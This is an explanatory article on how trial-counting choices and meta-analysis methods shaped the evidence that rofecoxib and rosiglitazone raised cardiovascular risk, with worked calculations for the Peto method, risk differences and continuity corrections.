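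| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 | 0.05 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 | 0.02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 | <0.001 |

The pooled result first reached the conventional threshold for statistical significance in June 2001, more than three years before Merck withdrew the drug. It barely reached it then, with a confidence interval starting at 1.00, but was clearly past it by April 2002. The 2004 estimate includes APPROVe, the trial that led to the withdrawal, so only the first three rows show what Merck could have known beforehand.

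The ratio of 2.18 looks the most alarming but is based on the least data. Its confidence interval is as wide as about 18 events, split evenly between two groups, would produce. By June 2001 the equivalent figure was about 136 events, and the estimate had dropped to 1.35. Detecting a 43% increase with 80% power takes about 245 events, and the pooled data did not reach that level of precision until after April 2002. If Ross's team had corrected for four looks at the data, the April 2002 result would have missed the O'Brien–Fleming threshold (about 0.012) and come close to Pocock's (0.018). These data were enough to justify a warning or a larger trial, but on their own they made a weaker case for withdrawal than the phrase "statistically significant in 2001" suggests.

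Restricting the pool to placebo controls deals with the naproxen objection. A placebo does not prevent heart attacks, so an excess on rofecoxib cannot be due to protection in the control group. The restriction also removes VIGOR, which had contributed heavily to Jüni's result. But a comparison with placebo does not show whether rofecoxib is riskier for someone with arthritis than the ibuprofen they would otherwise take.

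Doctors could not have done this analysis at the time because six of the trials were unpublished and came to light only through the litigation, as MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reported. Those six trials included 36% of all the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe.

Medical records would not have given a much earlier warning either. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, a British study from 2026, compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a major cardiovascular event with 10,745 who had not. The higher risk in current users than in past users became statistically significant only after the drug had been on the market for three years, when the ratio was 1.46 (1.18 to 1.81). The estimate after two years was almost the same, 1.48, but its interval included 1.

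### When to stop counting

Some patients in every long trial stop taking their tablets. An on-treatment analysis counts events only while patients are taking the drug and, usually, for a short period afterwards, such as 14 days. An intention-to-treat analysis counts all patients' events until the trial ends, keeping patients in the groups to which they were randomly assigned.

If a drug does harm only while people take it, events after they stop are unrelated to the drug and pull the ratio towards 1, so an on-treatment analysis is more likely to detect the harm. But if the harm outlasts the treatment, an on-treatment analysis misses part of it. It can also be biased when side effects make people drop out. For example, rofecoxib raises blood pressure, and if patients whose blood pressure rises leave the trial, their later heart attacks aren't counted in the rofecoxib group.

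In *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, Psaty and Kronmal (2008) traced the death counts in Merck's trials through company documents made public in a New Jersey lawsuit. Trial 078 tested whether 25 mg of rofecoxib a day could prevent Alzheimer's disease in 1,457 people with mild memory problems, and lasted up to four years. Trial 091 tested whether the same dose slowed the disease over one year in 692 people with probable or possible Alzheimer's.

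These are the deaths on rofecoxib and placebo in three different counts:

| Count | Trial 091 | Trial 078 | Both trials | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 | 13 v 3 | 21 v 9 | 34 v 12 | 2.99 (1.55 to 5.77) |
| Merck's report to FDA, July 2001 | 14 v 8 | 15 v 9 | 29 v 17 | 1.72 (0.95 to 3.11) |
| Kronmal's analysis of the completed trials | | | 57 v 29 | 2.13 (1.36 to 3.33) |

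The ratios in the first and last rows are hazard ratios from Psaty and Kronmal. The middle one is a simple risk ratio calculated from the totals.

In April 2001, Merck's statistician used intention-to-treat counts and found that patients on rofecoxib were dying at about three times the rate of those on placebo. Three months later, the company gave FDA figures with different cut-offs. For trial 078, it counted deaths only up to 14 days after treatment, which left out six deaths on rofecoxib and none on placebo. For trial 091, it included the three months after the trial ended, which added one death on rofecoxib and five on placebo. Each change reduced the difference, and together they made it non-significant. Psaty and Kronmal describe the figures given to FDA as on-treatment counts, but that fits only trial 078. They also note that Merck did not clearly explain in the report how it had arrived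 at its numbers.

The FDA noticed an excess of deaths and asked Merck in December 2001 whether the board monitoring the safety of trial 078 knew about the deaths and had commented on the ethics of continuing. Merck replied that the trial had no such board. It described the differences as small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations", and said it had not passed the figures to the ethics committees at the trial sites because it did not believe there was a safety problem.

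A month before that exchange, Merck had circulated slides for an internal meeting that combined trials 078 and 091 with a third Alzheimer's trial, which the company had stopped early and never published. In the pooled data, the death rate on rofecoxib was 2.56 times that on placebo by intention to treat (p = 0.001). It was 2.43 times as high in the on-treatment analysis, which Merck preferred, and that increase was also statistically significant (p = 0.015). Trial 078 ran for about two more years, during which another 20 people died in the rofecoxib group and 12 in the placebo group. Merck sent the FDA the intention-to-treat figures in 2003.

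Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, testified in November 2004 that cardiovascular event rates had not differed in two of the Alzheimer's trials, according to KFF Health News' *2002 Study Submitted to FDA Showed Possible Heart Risks Related To Vioxx*. His statement is compatible with a large difference in deaths, because Merck's cardiovascular outcome covered clots and would miss, for example, a death from heart failure. In Kronmal's analysis, heart disease accounted for 21 deaths on rofecoxib and 6 on placebo, while cancer deaths were nearly equal (12 and 11). Assigning a cause to an elderly patient's death takes judgement, so the difference in total deaths is the firmer result.

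### APPROVe, counted twice

The APPROVe trial tested whether taking 25 mg of rofecoxib a day for three years would stop bowel polyps from coming back. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported the trial's cardiovascular results for 2,586 people, counting events up to 14 days after the last dose. An adjudication committee confirmed clot-related events in 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Heart attacks accounted for much of the difference, with 21 on rofecoxib and 9 on placebo. Ten people died in each group.

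Bresalier and colleagues also reported that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months, and Merck relied on this in defending itself against tens of thousands of lawsuits. The finding came from splitting the trial in half after seeing the data:

| Period | Events, rofecoxib v placebo | Rate per 100 patient-years | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18 | 22 v 20 | 1.33 v 1.13 | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
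| Months 19–36 | 24 v 6 | 1.71 v 0.38 | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |

The rate on rofecoxib rose only slightly between the two halves. Most of the change in the ratio came from the placebo group, whose rate fell by two-thirds after 18 months for no obvious reason. The interval for the first half includes a doubling of risk, so it did not show that short-term use was safe. Heart failure and related problems, which the committee did not adjudicate, had already become more common on rofecoxib by about five months.

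The 14-day limit was also a problem in this trial, because 32% of the rofecoxib group stopped treatment early, compared with 25% of the placebo group. High blood pressure led 25 people to stop taking rofecoxib and 7 to stop taking placebo.

Merck later funded a longer follow-up. Baron and colleagues (2008), in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*, tried to trace every participant for at least a year after treatment and obtained cardiovascular data for 84% of them. On the same composite outcome as Merck's 2001 pool, the count rose from 34 v 18 to 59 v 34. The ratio fell from 2.06 (1.16 to 3.64) to 1.79 (1.17 to 2.73), and the new ratio did not change substantially over time. Counting events for longer gave a slightly smaller but more precise estimate here, whereas in trial 078 it had increased the excess of deaths. Analysts cannot know in advance how the choice of count will change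 the result, so they have good reason to fix the main count beforehand and publish both.

It is less certain whether the risk persisted after people stopped taking rofecoxib. The increase in the year after treatment was not significant on its own, and Baron's team warned that the numbers were too small for detailed conclusions about when the risk began and ended, as MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity* reported. Trial 078 offers some evidence that the risk did persist. In a 2010 letter on that trial, Ross and Marvin Konstam, the lead author of Merck's 2001 pool, reported 22 cardiovascular events in the rofecoxib group and 6 in the placebo group after patients had stopped treatment (p = 0.02), according to BMJ's *Cardiovascular risk of rofecoxib persists after discontinuation* (2011). But people stop taking a drug for different reasons than they stop taking a placebo, so the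 groups may no longer have been comparable.

The journal that published the first APPROVe results issued a correction in 2006. According to 6abc's *Vioxx risk lingers after stopping drug*, the journal stated in it that the risk had been higher throughout treatment. Merck still maintained that the risk began at about 18 months.

### Paid by one side or the other

Merck rejected the 2009 analysis. In *Nothing is more important than patient safety*, a letter to the Irish Times on the company's behalf, Rogers objected that Ross's team had ignored the adjudication committees' decisions. As a result, he wrote, the team had included electrocutions, infections and injuries, as well as events long after patients had stopped treatment. He added that all the authors were paid consultants to lawyers suing Merck.

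Ross's team disclosed that all its members had worked for the plaintiffs. Kronmal had also been a paid expert witness for plaintiffs, but Psaty had taken no part in the litigation. The 2005 APPROVe article had twelve authors, of whom five were Merck employees who owned company stock and seven had received consulting fees from Merck. Jüni and colleagues had funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation and declared no conflict of interest.

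Some of the objections can be tested without trusting either side. The electrocutions were included because the analysis counted deaths from any cause. Accidents unrelated to the drug should occur about equally often in both groups, so including them would make rofecoxib look safer than it was. In APPROVe, investigators reported 77 clot-related events on rofecoxib and 44 on placebo, and the adjudication committee confirmed 46 and 26. It rejected about 40% of the reports in each group, which left the ratio at 1.9 either way. Adjudication could still have mattered more in other trials, and readers cannot rule that out without the patient-level data from all 30.

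Counting deaths requires no adjudication, and Merck's researchers eventually published most of the deaths in trials 078 and 091. In a 2004 article on trial 091, they reported 9 deaths on rofecoxib and 2 on placebo, and called them "non-drug related". In a 2005 article on trial 078, they reported 24 deaths on rofecoxib and 15 on placebo during treatment or soon after, and another 17 and 5 later on. They did not test the difference in deaths in either article, and in both they described rofecoxib as generally well tolerated. The published figures add up to 50 deaths among 1,071 people on rofecoxib and 22 among 1,078 on placebo, a risk ratio of 2.29 (1.40 to 3.75).

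## Rosiglitazone: the 2007 meta-analysis of posted results

Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, treats type 2 diabetes by making the body more sensitive to insulin. The FDA approved it in May 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. Cardiovascular disease accounts for more than 65% of deaths in people with diabetes, but the early trials were too small to show whether the drug prevented or caused heart attacks. *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) pooled 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone.

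Nissen and Wolski, of the Cleveland Clinic, took most of their data from a public website that GSK ran, while rosiglitazone (Avandia) was still one of the company's best-selling drugs. By contrast, outside researchers got Merck's data on rofecoxib through lawsuits, years after Merck had withdrawn the drug.

### A lawsuit over a different drug

GSK agreed to post its results because of a dispute over an antidepressant, paroxetine (Paxil). In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the company, alleging that it had failed to disclose trial results on Paxil in children and adolescents. GSK announced a public register of its trials later that month. It settled the suit in August for $2.5 million without admitting that it had broken the law.

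The New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* required GSK to post a summary of every trial it had sponsored and completed after 27 December 2000, and of older trials if they were "material to a physician's medical judgment" about a drug it was actively promoting. GSK had until the end of 2005 to post the backlog, and had to post results of new trials of drugs already on sale within ten months of completion. The attorney general could request full reports and raw data at random to check the summaries, and for ten years GSK's chief legal officer had to certify that the company was complying. GSK did not have to publish the full reports or the patient-level data, and agreed only to share them with researchers "in its sole discretion".

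GSK planned to start with Avandia, posting summaries of 65 trials on 1 September 2004 that had taken 30 employees a month to prepare, according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*. Each summary had more than 20 categories of information, including the trial's original purpose and its results on benefits and side effects. CMAJ reported that GSK also had to disclose how severe the side effects were, whether the investigators had changed their methods partway through and whether they had stopped the trial early. The table of adverse events, which gave totals for each treatment group, was the useful part for Nissen and Wolski.

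### From 116 trials to 42

Nissen and Wolski screened 116 trials. They required a randomised control group, more than 24 weeks of treatment and a similar length of treatment in every group, and 48 trials qualified. Six of these had no recorded heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths. They left those six out because an odds ratio cannot be calculated for a trial without events. Other researchers questioned this decision when they later reanalysed the data.

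| Source | Trials | Of these, unpublished | Patients, rosiglitazone v control |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's files from the 1999 approval | 5 | 1 | 1,967 v 793 |
| GSK's register | 35 | 26 | 9,502 v 5,961 |
| Two large recent trials, DREAM and ADOPT | 2 | 0 | 4,091 v 5,529 |
| Total | 42 | 27 | 15,560 v 12,283 |

Someone who searched only the journals would have found 15 of the 42 trials. The DREAM trial tested whether rosiglitazone could prevent diabetes in people at high risk. The ADOPT trial compared how long rosiglitazone and two older drugs, metformin and glyburide, kept blood sugar under control.

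The rosiglitazone groups had 86 heart attacks and the control groups had 72, for a pooled odds ratio of 1.43 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). There were 39 cardiovascular deaths in the rosiglitazone groups and 22 in the control groups, and the odds ratio of 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74) was just short of statistical significance. Nissen and Wolski also analysed deaths from any cause, which they had not planned to do, and found an odds ratio of 1.18 (0.89 to 1.55).

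Much of the argument over rofecoxib was about whether naproxen had protected the control groups. Nissen and Wolski could check for a similar effect because their controls had taken a placebo or one of several kinds of diabetes drug. The odds ratio for heart attacks was above 1 against each of placebo, metformin, insulin and the sulfonylureas (the class that includes glyburide). No single comparison drug was therefore likely to explain the excess, though each subgroup was small.

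They were less sure how the drug might cause heart attacks. Rosiglitazone raised LDL ("bad") cholesterol by an average of 18.6% over 26 weeks at the higher dose. But cholesterol usually takes years to cause damage, and trials of 24 to 52 weeks gave much the same odds ratio as the whole pool. The drug also makes some patients retain fluid, which puts extra strain on the heart.

### Observed minus expected

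Many of the trials had only one or two heart attacks, sometimes all in the same group. Inverse-variance weighting needs a workaround when one group has no heart attacks. Nissen and Wolski used the Peto method instead, which estimates how many of a trial's heart attacks would have occurred in the treated group if the drug made no difference, then compares that estimate with the actual number.

Suppose a trial has n₁ treated patients and n₂ controls, N in total, and D events across both groups. The expected number of events in the treated group is

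E = D × n₁/N

If O is the number observed there, the variance of O (how much it would vary by chance if the drug had no effect) is

V = D × (n₁/N) × (n₂/N) × (N − D)/(N − 1)

The log odds ratio is then approximately

ln OR = (O − E)/V

with a standard error of 1/√V.

In ADOPT, 27 of the 1,456 patients on rosiglitazone had heart attacks, as did 41 of the 2,895 on the older drugs. Rosiglitazone patients made up 33.5% of the trial, so they should have had 22.8 of the 68 heart attacks. They had 4.2 more. The variance is 68 × 0.335 × 0.665 × 0.985, or 14.9. Dividing 4.2 by 14.9 gives a log odds ratio of 0.285, which converts to an odds ratio of 1.33, with an interval of 0.80 to 2.21.

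To pool the trials, the analyst adds up all the values of O − E, adds up all the values of V, and divides the first total by the second:

| Trials | Heart attacks, rosiglitazone v control | O − E | V | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADOPT | 27 v 41 | 4.2 | 14.9 | 1.33 (0.80 to 2.21) |
| DREAM | 15 v 9 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 1.65 (0.74 to 3.68) |
| 40 other trials | 44 v 22 | 5.6 | 15.3 | 1.45 (0.88 to 2.39) |
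| All 42 | 86 v 72 | 12.9 | 36.1 | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) |

The totals for all 42 trials are calculated from the published odds ratio and its confidence interval, and the row for the 40 other trials subtracts ADOPT and DREAM from those totals. Across all 42 trials, patients on rosiglitazone had about 13 more heart attacks than the 73 expected. The intervals for ADOPT, DREAM and the 40 other trials all include 1, and only the combined result is significant. ADOPT accounts for about 41% of the total variance, which this method uses as the weight.

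The Peto method can include a trial with a single heart attack. If the groups are the same size and the heart attack happened on rosiglitazone, the observed minus expected count (O − E) is 0.5 and its variance (V) is 0.25, and the analyst adds these to the totals. But the Peto formula is an approximation that works best when the two groups are about the same size, and in many of these trials they were not. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, found similar odds ratios with methods less prone to bias from unequal groups.

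### Why the raw totals point the other way

Simply adding up the patients across the trials gives the opposite impression. Heart attacks occurred in 86 of 15,560 people on rosiglitazone (0.55%) and 72 of 12,283 controls (0.59%). Rücker and Schumacher calculated an odds ratio of 0.94 (0.69 to 1.29) from these totals, which is at most weak evidence that rosiglitazone was slightly protective. GlaxoSmithKline's *Cardiovascular Safety of Rosiglitazone* (2007), a briefing for the FDA's advisers, gave the two percentages next to the odds ratio of 1.43 and did not explain why they disagreed.

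Most of the explanation lies in ADOPT, whose median follow-up of four years gave patients far longer to have a heart attack than a six-month trial did. The risk of heart attack in ADOPT was 1.85% on rosiglitazone and 1.42% on the older drugs, several times the average in the other trials. Because ADOPT tested rosiglitazone against two other drugs, it also had about two control patients for each patient on rosiglitazone. It therefore contributed 24% of the pool's controls and 57% of the heart attacks among them, but only 9% of the rosiglitazone patients.

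The 40 smaller trials had more people on rosiglitazone (11,469) than in control groups (6,754), partly because some trials had several rosiglitazone groups, which Nissen and Wolski combined. Many of these trials were short and had few heart attacks in any group. Most people in the rosiglitazone total therefore came from short trials, while the control total includes a large number of people followed for years.

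Without ADOPT, the raw risks become 0.42% on rosiglitazone (59 of 14,104) and 0.33% among the controls (31 of 9,388), so the simple totals now point towards harm as well. The Peto method avoids this form of Simpson's paradox by comparing patients within each trial, so longer follow-up in a trial increases its expected count along with its observed count.

Rücker and Schumacher compared patients within each trial and estimated one extra heart attack for about every 489 people treated with rosiglitazone. The interval around this estimate reached down to zero, so the data were also compatible with no extra heart attacks.

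### What the summaries left out

Nissen and Wolski acknowledged the weaknesses of their data. They had totals for each group but no data on individual patients, so they could not count how many people had either a heart attack or a cardiovascular death. A patient who died of a heart attack might appear in both totals. Only DREAM described any adjudication of these events, and the definitions of a heart attack were not available.

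Nissen and Wolski also did not know when each heart attack happened. They used odds ratios, which ignore differences in how long patients were followed, and thought this reasonable because the planned length of treatment was similar in every group. But patients do not all stay to the end of a trial. According to GSK's briefing, ADOPT had 4,954 patient-years on rosiglitazone, or 3.4 years per person, compared with 2.9 years per person on glyburide, so patients on rosiglitazone had more time in which to have a recorded heart attack.

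Counting heart attacks per patient-year reduces ADOPT's ratio from 1.33 to about 1.22. The pooled ratio then falls only slightly, to roughly 1.38, but it is no longer statistically significant because its interval runs from just under 1.00 to 1.90. This correction is rough because it assumes that the heart attacks and the patient-years cover the same periods, and it leaves the other 41 trials unchanged.

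The result was just as sensitive to how doctors had diagnosed the events. If as few as two or three of the 86 heart attacks on rosiglitazone had been something else, the p-value would have risen above 0.05. The pooled trials recorded 158 heart attacks in all, but reliably detecting a 43% increase takes about 245. So the analysis gave good reason to suspect harm but could not establish how large it was.

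GSK could have settled several of these points from its own records, which Nissen had asked for. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010), the company offered patient-level data only if one of its own statisticians did the analysis. Nissen refused, saying he needed to stay independent. In the 2007 article, he and Wolski called on GSK to hand the data to an outside academic centre.

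### The pools that GSK and the FDA already had

GSK had already pooled its patient-level data and found an excess. Its first analysis, in 2005, covered 11,586 people and gave a statistically significant hazard ratio of 1.29. The company sent preliminary results to the FDA in October 2005, about 19 months before Nissen and Wolski's article appeared.

The final version went to the FDA in August 2006. It covered 42 double-blind trials with 14,237 patients. There were 171 events among 8,604 people on rosiglitazone (1.99%) and 85 among 5,633 controls (1.51%), and the hazard ratio was 1.31 (1.01 to 1.70). Both analyses pooled randomised trials, although the Senate report calls them "observational".

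GSK counted a wider range of events than Nissen and Wolski did. Its outcome was myocardial ischaemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle), which includes angina as well as heart attacks. Three company doctors reviewed the reports without knowing which treatment each patient had received. An outside cardiologist also reviewed the serious events and settled any disagreements. The analysis included 256 events, many of them less serious than a heart attack.

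GSK also split the trials into seven comparisons, according to what the patients and their controls were taking. All seven odds ratios were above 1. The highest were for adding rosiglitazone to metformin (2.72) and to insulin (2.07). Only the metformin result was significant, and GSK suggested that it might be due to an unusually low number of events among the controls.

In August 2006, GSK proposed adding the analysis to Avandia's label, but the FDA had not approved the change by July 2007. GSK regarded the pooled analysis as a way of generating hypotheses and argued that later evidence had not confirmed the finding. It cited ADOPT, DREAM and a study of 33,363 patients in a US managed-care database. ADOPT and DREAM were weak support for this argument. Both had more heart attacks on rosiglitazone than expected, by a margin close to the pooled estimate, and both were too small to show an increase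 of that size reliably.

By early May 2007 the FDA had a pooled analysis of its own. GSK's head of research, Moncef Slaoui, wrote to colleagues on 8 May that the FDA, Nissen and GSK had all reached "comparable conclusions", with ischaemic events increased by 30% to 43%. Nissen's article was not yet public, but a GSK consultant reviewing it for the journal had faxed the confidential manuscript to the company on 3 May, the day after Nissen submitted it. A GSK statistician checked the analysis by another method and saw "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings as presented".

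When the journal published the article on 21 May, GSK said that it strongly disagreed with the conclusions, which it said were based on incomplete evidence and a method with significant limitations. In *GSK rejects conclusions of Senate Committee on Finance Staff Report on Avandia*, the company later accused the Senate investigators of cherry-picking from its documents. The method's limitations were real, and Nissen and Wolski had listed most of them. But GSK's own pooled analysis, which had patient-level data and blinded review, also showed an excess.

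The agreement among the three pools is weaker evidence than it seems. GSK noted that its trials largely overlapped with Nissen and Wolski's, so a chance excess of heart attacks in those trials would have affected both analyses. The agreement does show that the finding didn't depend on one team's choice of outcome or statistical method.

### Warnings, votes and sales

The FDA issued a safety alert on the day the article appeared, advising people taking rosiglitazone to talk to their doctors about a "potentially significant" increase in heart attacks and heart-related deaths. The advice was based largely on the new meta-analysis, according to NEJM Clinician.

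The agency moved a meeting of its outside advisers from November to 30 July because results from three meta-analyses had become available, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA advisory panel votes to keep rosiglitazone on market* (2007). The advisers voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk, according to the review *Thiazolidinediones*. They then voted almost unanimously to keep it on the market. The committee's chair wrote in *The Rosiglitazone Story* (2007) that the conclusion about risk was based mainly on the three meta-analyses.

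At the same meeting, FDA scientists estimated that rosiglitazone had been associated with about 83,000 extra heart attacks since its launch. Such an estimate multiplies a small difference in risk by a very large number of users, so it is at least as uncertain as the pooled ratio. But it shows why a 43% increase mattered for such a widely used drug, even though fewer than 1 in 100 trial patients had a heart attack.

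In August 2007 the FDA put a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about heart failure on rosiglitazone and its competitor pioglitazone. Heart failure was a better-established side effect of both drugs, separate from heart attacks. For the November revision, GSK agreed to mention a possible increase in heart attacks in rosiglitazone's boxed warning, according to I.M. Matters' *Rosiglitazone controversy has internists scratching their heads* (2008). *Rosiglitazone and pioglitazone utilization from January 2007 through May 2008* records that the new label also warned about taking rosiglitazone with insulin or with nitrates (angina drugs).

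Doctors and patients reacted before the label changed, and prescriptions fell sharply within weeks of the article. In the first quarter of 2008, Avandia's worldwide sales were 56% lower than a year earlier, and its US sales were down 66%, according to The Pharma Letter's *Increased physican concern over Rxing Avandia*. Annual revenue dropped from $2.2 billion in 2006 to $1.2 billion by the end of 2008, Medical Xpress (2010) reported. Sales fell while RECORD, GSK's large trial of rosiglitazone's effects on the heart, was still running.

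## Rosiglitazone: how the choice of statistics changes the answer

The 2007 meta-analysis of rosiglitazone found odds ratios of 1.43 for heart attack (p = 0.03) and 1.64 for cardiovascular death (p = 0.06). Both p-values are so close to 0.05 that a defensible change of method could move either one across that threshold.

George Diamond and colleagues made that point within three months. They tried six alternative methods, according to the review *The Blow Up*. Rücker and Schumacher report that the resulting odds ratios for heart attack ranged from 1.26 to 1.36, and that most were not statistically significant. A non-significant ratio of 1.3 doesn't show that the risk is unchanged, although HealthDay's *Researchers fault recent meta analysis on rosiglitazone* reported that patients on the drug had "neither an increased nor decreased risk". Diamond's team argued that the data were too uncertain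 to settle the question, and that only trials designed to measure the drug's cardiovascular effects would settle it.

In 2009 Friedrich and colleagues extracted the data again from GSK's register and varied the analysts' choices one at a time, so readers can see which choices affect the result.

### Which comparisons are fair

If one group takes rosiglitazone and the other takes metformin, a difference in heart attacks could be due to either drug. The 2007 pool included trials like this, as well as three-group trials in which Nissen and Wolski had merged patients taking rosiglitazone alone with patients taking it alongside another diabetes drug.

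Friedrich's team removed seven trials, including the large ADOPT trial, and kept only the matching groups from three others, so that the groups being compared differed only in rosiglitazone. The estimates for heart attack and cardiovascular death both rose. Their p-values fell to 0.01 and 0.03, so cardiovascular death, which had narrowly missed significance, now reached it. Removing ADOPT alone doesn't account for this, because it raises the Peto odds ratio for heart attack to about 1.50 but widens the confidence interval to roughly 0.98 to 2.30, which includes 1.

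Diamond's team had objected that metformin might protect the heart, which would make rosiglitazone look harmful by comparison. If that explained the result, the estimate should have fallen when Friedrich's team removed the metformin comparisons, but it rose. The remaining trials address a narrower question, though, because they leave out the comparison a doctor needs when choosing between rosiglitazone and metformin.

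Diamond's team also questioned pooling diabetes trials with trials in Alzheimer's disease or psoriasis. A separate meta-analysis by Singh, Loke and Furberg avoided this by using only four trials, all in people with diabetes or pre-diabetes and lasting at least a year. It found a risk ratio for heart attack of 1.43 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.91).

That result depended on which heart attacks were counted. Singh's team had used only serious events from ADOPT and only events leading to hospital admission from another trial, and had added one DREAM patient whom the published article left out. Friedrich and colleagues considered each decision reasonable, but each raised the ratio. When they switched to the 2007 counting rules and used only adjudicated events from the interim results of GSK's RECORD trial, the p-value rose from 0.02 to 0.07. Singh and Loke replied that they had applied similar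 categories across trials, and that their own check with adjudicated events had also shown an increased risk.

### Ratios and differences

The risk difference is the risk in the treated group minus the risk in the control group. Unlike a ratio, it exists for a trial in which nobody had a heart attack, because 0 minus 0 is 0. The Mantel-Haenszel version averages the differences and weights each trial by its size:

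pooled difference = Σw(p₁ − p₂) / Σw, where w = n₁n₂/N

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two risks, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and N is their total.

Friedrich's team found 12 more trials on the register that met the 2007 entry rules but had recorded no heart attacks and no cardiovascular deaths. This brought the total to 54 trials with 30,242 patients. Of the 54 trials, 16 had no heart attacks and 31 had no cardiovascular deaths. The pooled risk difference across all 54 was not significant for heart attack (p = 0.06) or for cardiovascular death (p = 0.16).

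With this method, adding trials without events shrinks the pooled difference and its standard error by the same proportion, so the p-value doesn't change. In the invented example of four trials, with 28 heart attacks on the drug and 12 among the controls, the pooled difference is 4.0 per 1,000 patients, with an interval of 0.9 to 7.1. Adding two more trials of the same size with no heart attacks reduces both the difference and its standard error by a third, giving 2.7 per 1,000 with an interval of 0.6 to 4.7. Consistent with this, Rücker and Schumacher got a p-value of 0.055 when they calculated the same kind of risk difference from the original 42 trials. The rosiglitazone result lost significance because of the switch from the Peto odds ratio to the risk difference, and the 12 extra trials had almost no effect on its significance.

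Switching to risk differences can be expected to reduce statistical significance somewhat. *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* (Friedrich, Adhikari and Beyene, 2007) cites simulations in which risk differences gave wider confidence intervals, and so less power, than other measures when events were rare.

A risk difference also depends heavily on who was in the trials and how long they lasted. In the comparisons where only rosiglitazone differed between groups, the drug added 0.21 percentage points to the risk of heart attack (0.01 to 0.41), or one extra heart attack for every 476 people treated (244 to 10,000). That average combines trials of six months with trials of several years, so it does not describe any particular patient's risk over any particular period. A ratio usually carries over better from one group of patients to another.

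Patients do need the absolute figure, however. *The Blow Up* rightly criticizes headlines about a 43% increase for not showing how few people had heart attacks. But it makes the point with the crude totals, which wrongly suggest that heart attacks were slightly less common on rosiglitazone.

### Adding a half to nothing

Jüni's team added 0.5 to every count in the tables of rofecoxib trials that had no heart attacks in one group. This is called a continuity correction, and some analysts also apply it to trials with no events at all.

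Take a trial with 200 treated patients and 100 controls, none of whom had a heart attack. After the correction, the treated group has 0.5 events and 200.5 non-events, and the control group has 0.5 and 100.5. The odds ratio is

(0.5/200.5) / (0.5/100.5) = 0.50

The trial now suggests that the drug halves the risk of heart attack, even though no heart attacks occurred. This happens because the half-event added to each group is a smaller share of the larger group.

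One such trial has little influence, since its interval runs from 0.01 to 25. But a pool may contain many of them. Sweeting and colleagues proposed a correction in 2004 that takes group size into account. It adds 0.67 to the cells of the group with 200 patients and 0.33 to the cells of the group with 100, which makes the odds ratio exactly 1. The table shows what happens when an analyst adds ten of these trials to the four invented ones, using inverse-variance weights:

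| Pool | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Four trials with events | 2.33 | 1.18 to 4.57 |
| Plus ten empty trials, 0.5 in every cell | 1.64 | 0.91 to 2.97 |
| Plus ten empty trials, correction matched to group size | 1.95 | 1.07 to 3.56 |

The matched correction no longer produces a false protective effect, but it still pulls the ratio towards 1 because it treats each trial with no events as weak evidence of no difference.

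The problem also affects trials with a single event. If one of the 200 treated patients has a heart attack and none of the 100 controls does, adding 0.5 gives an odds ratio of 1.5, the matched correction gives 2.5 and the Peto method gives 4.5. One event is too few to tell which figure is closest to the truth, but the usual correction of adding 0.5 is the most favourable to the drug whenever the treated group is larger. The smaller rosiglitazone trials had far more treated patients than controls overall.

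Gronsbell, McCaw and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Inference for Random Effects Meta-Analyses for Small, Sparse Data*, ran several methods on the 48 trials that had qualified for the 2007 meta-analysis, including the six it left out:

| Method | Heart attack, odds ratio | Cardiovascular death, odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Peto | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) | 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74) |
| Mantel-Haenszel, no correction | 1.42 (1.03 to 1.98) | 1.70 (0.98 to 2.93) |
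| Mantel-Haenszel, 0.5 added | 1.23 (0.92 to 1.65) | 1.13 (0.76 to 1.69) |
| Inverse-variance random effects, 0.5 added | 1.23 (0.91 to 1.67) | 1.10 (0.73 to 1.66) |

The two Mantel-Haenszel rows differ only in the correction, which removes nearly half of the excess in heart attacks and most of the excess in deaths. The correction affects deaths more because 25 of the 48 trials had no deaths, compared with 10 that had no heart attacks.

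Friedrich and colleagues argued that the lower estimates from Diamond's team probably reflected the bias towards no effect that inverse-variance and Mantel-Haenszel odds ratios show when events are very rare. Friedrich's team used less biased methods and got estimates close to the Peto odds ratio. This weakens Diamond's critique, because results from six methods that mostly share a bias do not count as six independent failures to find harm. Diamond was right, though, that the 2007 article should have shown how far its result depended on the method.

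### Whether an empty trial is evidence

Statisticians still disagree about whether a trial with no events in either group can tell us anything about a ratio.

The case for leaving such trials out starts from the total number of events. If the true risk ratio is r and events are rare, each event falls in the treated group with probability

r·n₁ / (r·n₁ + n₂)

In a trial with 200 treated patients and 100 controls, the chance that a given event occurred in the treated group is 67% if the drug is harmless and 80% if it doubles the risk. Each event therefore gives a little evidence about the risk ratio, r. A trial with no events gives none, because every value of r fits it equally well.

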